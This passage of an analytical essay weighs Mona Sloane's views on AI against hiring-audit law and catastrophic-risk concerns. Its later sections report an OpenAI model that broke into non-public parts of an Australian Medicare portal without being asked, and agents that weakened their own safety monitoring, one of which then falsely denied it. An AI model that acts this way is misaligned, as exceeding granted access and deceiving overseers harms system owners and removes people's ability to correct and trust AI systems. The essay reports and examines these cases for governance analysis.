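The product is a "nutritional label" inside the software. Part of it stays fixed and explains how the system works in general. The rest changes with each search, so that a recruiter can judge how well the results fit her query and then refine it. A recruiter who asked for New York City and got people in New Jersey might learn from the label that the system had treated the location as a preference. The researchers suggest testing whether the label helps through interviews, diaries of recruiters' work and, where possible,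 an A/B test, in which some users see the label and others don't.

The changing part of the label needs information that only the vendor has. Simpson and colleagues built a resource that doesn't need vendors' consent, the TARAI Index, which is a public database of recruiting tools. It covers what each product does, what its maker claims, the assumptions built into it and how clearly the maker explains its use of AI. Buyers can use the index to compare products before purchase, but it can't establish whether the makers' claims are true, because makers don't have to publish evidence for them.

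Both projects also serve recruiters first. An applicant needs different information, such as whether software rejected her and how to challenge the decision. Contextual transparency implies that she should get a separate disclosure, designed with applicants.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried to make employers disclose some of this through Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers must have an independent auditor check a covered tool for race and sex bias every year, and must publish the results. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. Employers must also give candidates at least ten days' notice before using the tool.

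The central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1. So would a personality test whose results depended on file format, as long as men and women of all races used the same formats. Sloane is right to object to narrow audits here, because this one can't distinguish a fair test from random selection.

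*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out historical data from certain periods, as long as the published results disclose this.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A firm that says its recruiters treat the scores as suggestions may conclude that it has nothing to audit. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who co-wrote the stability audit,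 told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless" because of this discretion.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and that 75% of test calls about the law went to the wrong place. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, says that the department had found one, and that it received only two complaints in two years. Applicants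 often don't know that software has screened them, the Comptroller's office said in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which may explain why there were so few complaints. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

This record supports only part of Sloane's 2021 warning. The law has been ineffective, but there is little evidence here that audits improved anyone's reputation, because so few employers published one. Showing that audits legitimise bad products would require examples of employers or vendors using a clean bias audit to defend a tool that doesn't measure what it claims to.

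Supporters of narrow audits can reasonably reply to Sloane that a regulator can enforce a ratio but not an inquiry into the intellectual history of personality testing. A vendor facing a broad audit would hire an expert to declare its theory sound, and the city would have to find another to disagree. A narrow audit is also easier to standardise. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software to run the New York tests. However, they work for an auditing company that benefits from such laws, and they list problems with the required metrics and the reliability of the data. The 17 potential violations the Comptroller found also suggest that officials can spot breaches of a narrow rule if they look properly.

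But much of what Sloane wants to examine can be narrow and measurable too. Rhea's team tested a question about validity by requiring a correlation of at least 0.90, which an inspector could check as easily as an impact ratio. A better law would require both numbers, along with evidence that the scores predict job performance, and would stop employers from deciding for themselves whether it applies to them. The history of the underlying theory is better left to buyers, and to regulators deciding whether to allow a type of tool at all.

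Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and the audits begin in 2028, so it is too early to know whether Illinois will check them more carefully than New York City checked the audits it required.

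## Does her view hold up against advanced AI and catastrophic risk?

Laws for frontier developers respond partly to the fear that a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe. Sloane's studies of recruiting and transcription have little to do with that fear. In her book *Predicted*, published in May 2026, she argues that the greatest danger is instead the way societies have come to rely on prediction.

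### The prediction paradigm

Sloane calls AI a social infrastructure, meaning an underlying system that shapes how people relate to one another and to institutions. She thinks it affects ideas, people and resources in a similar way to a motorway, which makes some journeys easy and others hardly worth attempting. In *'A dangerous proposition'*, Live Science's excerpt from the book, she compares AI systems to the oracles of ancient Greece. Her everyday examples are her email's spam filter and her bank's fraud detection.

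She contrasts these with an older use of prediction. In 1966 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap praised numbers because they let physicists state laws and predict how materials and energy will behave, which engineers need to know to build an aeroplane. Sloane argues that AI has turned this practical tool into "a logic for structuring social life". She calls the result the prediction paradigm. She thinks critics who see AI mainly as surveillance and capitalist extraction have made a "myopic diagnosis".

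In *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society*, an essay for her publisher, Sloane (2026) argues that "the biggest risk of AI" is that people "silently agree that our world maps onto a one-dimensional line" and stop wanting to debate where they are going. She proposes asking "What is social about AI?" of everything from chip production to the institutions that use the models, so that people can argue about choices they had taken for granted.

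Live Science's introduction to the excerpt is more dramatic than the excerpt. It calls AI an "omnipotent presence" and AGI "hypothetical", and neither phrase is Sloane's. She writes about how much power people attribute to AI. She also says she often has to check and fix its work, and sometimes gives up and does the job by hand.

### Is all AI prediction?

In the same essay, Sloane writes that prediction is the "design principle" behind every kind of AI, including rule-based systems, chatbots and agents. A spam filter fits this description because it estimates the probability that a message is junk. A language model fits it in part. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for results such as code that runs. The finished model tends to produce the kind of output that was rewarded, which may not be the most likely continuation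 of the text.

Rule-based systems don't fit at all. Tax software that applies a higher rate above a certain income doesn't predict anything. If the rule counted as a prediction because its author expected it to suit most taxpayers, a recipe would count as one too.

The word also covers two different activities. A chatbot that helps someone write a cover letter predicts words, while a tool that ranks her application predicts how she will perform. Only the second makes a forecast about her that an employer can act on. Sloane's argument does not depend on the claim about all AI, and it is much stronger if it is limited to software that scores people, which is common in the institutions she worries about, such as the labour market and healthcare.

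### Does prediction close off the future?

Predictions can be self-confirming. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its past employees and rejects everyone with a low score. It never finds out which of the rejected applicants would have done well, so next year's training data contain only people the tool scored highly. The company can keep hiring the same kind of person indefinitely without anyone having to argue for it. A University of Virginia announcement for a panel on the book describes the general worry that the prediction paradigm "forecloses debate before it starts" by settling questions in places most people never see.

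The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a similar argument about forecasts that executives announce in public. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of the podcast *Computer Says Maybe*, she describes a prediction as a command disguised as a description. If an executive says that AI will soon do your job, and enough companies believe it, they buy the product and reorganise around it, which makes the forecast come true.

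But many models predict probabilities, which leave more than one future open. An applicant with a 40% chance of succeeding in a job might succeed or fail, but an employer who sets the cut-off at 50% removes the chance to succeed. The employer's role fits Sloane's wider view that organisations matter as much as code, but it also means the employer could keep the model and change the cut-off.

Forecasts can start arguments too. Sloane welcomes local resistance to data centres, and one of the concerns she lists, that property values might plummet, is a prediction that has helped to open a debate. The recruiters she interviewed ran search after search to get round the software's guesses, so they had not silently agreed to anything either.

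She is least precise about causes. In the excerpt she writes that AI "hardens our social commitment to causality", but predictive software mostly relies on correlations and needs no theory of what causes what. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes the problem better in her endorsement on the University of California Press page for *Predicted*, writing that AI treats correlations as signs of causation. Publishers choose their endorsements, so the praise on that page is not an independent test of the book. Scholars from three other universities discussed the book at the University of Virginia's law school in September, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Mona Sloane joins U.Va. Law for a discussion of her book* (2026).

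A fair test of the premise would compare organisations before and after they adopt predictive tools, to see whether people consider fewer alternatives. The hiring example gives good reason to expect this in some organisations, but it doesn't support a claim about society as a whole.

### AGI, hype and the AI winter

In an essay for her publisher, Sloane describes AGI as "allegedly inevitable, but always-in-the-future". She writes that data centres have shifted people's worry from "the threat of robot overlords" to utility bills, noise and property values, which she calls "a good thing". In the book excerpt, she writes that "the problem of AI is not the rise of intelligent machines". She told an interviewer for the University of Virginia's short feature *Predicted* that she wrote the book because she saw a discussion "wrapped up in doom or boom".

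These statements are about where attention should go. She does not say that AGI is impossible or that AI could never cause a catastrophe, but calling AGI "always-in-the-future" suggests that nobody needs to plan for its arrival.

Her 2018 essay was bolder about the pace of change. Sloane wrote that AI was producing "gradual and complex" change, usually working alongside people rather than replacing them. She reported that critics of deep learning expected an AI winter, a slump in funding and interest like those of earlier decades. She then asked what would remain "once that happens", which treats their forecast as more or less settled.

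Other critics of hype expected a downturn. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, saw signs that it was starting, including falling AI share prices and disappointing returns for businesses. Sloane, Danks and Moss published *Tackling AI Hyping* the same year. The word "Hyping" in the title presents hype as something people do, in keeping with her approach to ethics. By 2026 she was also warning against oversimplifying this criticism. The book excerpt says AI systems are "not just a hype or a deception" devised by technology elites.

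The AI winter did not come. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

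This undercuts the 2018 essay's assumption of a coming winter, and "gradual" is now a poor description of AI's effect on mathematics. Her point that AI works alongside people holds up somewhat better. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, so one proof doesn't establish that it has arrived. But "always" is a risky word when a system can now do some of the hardest intellectual work, and policymakers would be unwise to assume that the rest will stay out of reach.

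None of this affects her findings about institutions. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might still rank job applicants using a worthless theory of personality, and the applicants might still have no way to object to the ranking. The claim that AI is infrastructure is probably stronger now, because people who hand a day's work to an agent depend more on the company that runs it.

### A break-in at a statistics portal

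A small incident in June 2026 best tests her dismissal of "robot overlords". Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model researching Australian public healthcare costs got into parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Anyone can download Medicare statistics from the portal, but the government says these parts were not public. The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password.

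Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI says the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

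The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the system |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
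| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

Researchers who study catastrophic risk can point out that the ordinary task of looking up healthcare costs didn't require breaking into a server, and no published account suggests that anyone asked the model to do so. A capable system that pursues a goal can find methods its developers never considered. If training produces that tendency, it will show up in well-run companies as well as careless ones. Good managers might notice sooner, but still only after the event. Noticing late was tolerable at a statistics portal, but it might not be if a more capable model got into a power grid.

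Noticing also depends on monitoring that works. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

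Another objection follows from Sloane's own wish for people to keep the future open for debate. A catastrophe that killed them, or left them unable to control what AI systems do, would close off far more futures than a hiring algorithm could. Her publisher's essay calls acceptance of a single future the biggest risk without comparing it with the risk of such a catastrophe.

Véliz (2026) offers a possible defence in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted*. When faced with claims such as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, she advises readers to ask who is making the prediction, what data it rests on and who benefits if people believe it. These are good questions about such a forecast, especially when it comes from a company about to sell shares. They are less useful against the Medicare case, because that break-in has already happened.

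The sociotechnical case begins with the 84 days between the break-in and the email. OpenAI didn't know what its model had done for roughly the first 58 days, then knew for the remaining 26 without telling Australia. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but in the second OpenAI chose to wait. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Albanese complained that it took "way too long", Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

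The Australian government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in Canberra. The agency took 11 days after reading the email to ask OpenAI for details, and it had also left a server open to instructions from anonymous visitors. In light of *AI and Procurement*, most of this looks like a failure to settle in advance who is responsible for what.

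Disputes over safety staff could also cause harm. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. The three fear that the affair has discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

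Competition may matter as well, since a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason not to stop alone. In *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), The Next Web reports that critics accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers of the critics' statement also cite the company's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

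Not all of these causes explain the Medicare case. Firings in October can't have caused a break-in in June. OpenAI discovered the activity in a review of training and evaluation, so there is no sign that pressure to release a product was responsible. Competition may still affect how freely a company lets its models use the internet during training. Late disclosure is the best documented of the three causes, but it explains only why Australia was unaware of the break-in for so long, not why the model broke in.

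To help separate the explanations, researchers could give one model the same tasks under loose and strict supervision, with different levels of access, and count how often it breaks rules. If the rate stayed high under the strictest arrangement, the model's own behaviour would be the main problem. If it fell close to zero, and not just because the model suspected a test, Sloane's emphasis on organisations would have much stronger support.

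### Where the two approaches meet

Sloane has also worked on safety in a more conventional sense. She and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman co-chaired the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). It took place over four days in June and July 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work unattended. The views in the proceedings are the speakers' and not necessarily hers. In the University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI*, she commented that voluntary risk guidelines are in organisations' "best interest, even in the absence of federal AI regulation". This is more optimistic than her German study, in which start-ups practised ethics when it met a business need.

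Several speakers doubted that a human supervisor would be enough. In *Safety in Context* (2025), a chapter of the National Academies' proceedings, David Bates of Harvard warned that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a study in which automation left fewer people with the experience to know when and how to intervene. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the human in the loop must not become a "fig leaf", according to TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*.

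A researcher worried about catastrophe could accept all of this. It implies that as AI becomes more capable, the people who are supposed to stop it lose some of the skills they need to do so. Retraining the model won't preserve those skills, so an organisation has to make sure that some people still do the work themselves.

The workshop also covered why employees fail to report safety problems. Cristina Banks of Berkeley explained that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. Amy Edmondson of Harvard listed reasons why employees keep quiet, including rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Even sophisticated monitoring of an AI model is of little use if staff are afraid to pass on the alerts. An AI company needs them to report strange behaviour early, when the evidence is ambiguous and the report may delay a launch.

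Mark Peters of Battelle, which does nuclear and biological work, suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks for AI. Oduro and Kneese, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society, likewise note that safety engineers have long studied people as well as machines. They cite official investigations of two self-driving car crashes. Both cars had suitable technical safety measures, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. They say they don't mean to devalue technical work, and they recommend that government agencies require vendors to evaluate how people use a system as well as what it can do.

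The comparison with cars has a limit, because the operators had working controls and failed to use them, whereas an agent that weakens its own monitoring interferes with the control itself. Better operator training would not fix that, so engineers would have to build monitoring that the agent can't change, and managers would have to refuse to run the agent without it.

Some of the workshop's proposals would affect both kinds of cause. In the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), Jill Crisman of the UL Digital Safety Research Institute calls for outside certification, and for companies to insure against the deaths, injuries and financial losses their AI tools cause. She thinks stronger warranties would encourage companies to release applications gradually. These measures would make rushing more expensive, a sensible answer to competitive pressure. They would work best for harms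 of the size that insurers already cover, since no insurer could pay for a true catastrophe.

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy went further and suggested prohibiting any system that people can't control after its release. Ravi Parikh, a physician on the planning committee, disagreed that humans must always be in control, arguing that autonomous systems can bring large benefits if experts help design them for a specific purpose. Parikh's condition is easier to meet for a program that reads one kind of medical scan than for a general-purpose agent with access to the internet. Rotenberg's rule is close to what many catastrophic-risk researchers want, but to apply it, a regulator would need technical tests of whether control works and the legal power to stop a release when it doesn't.
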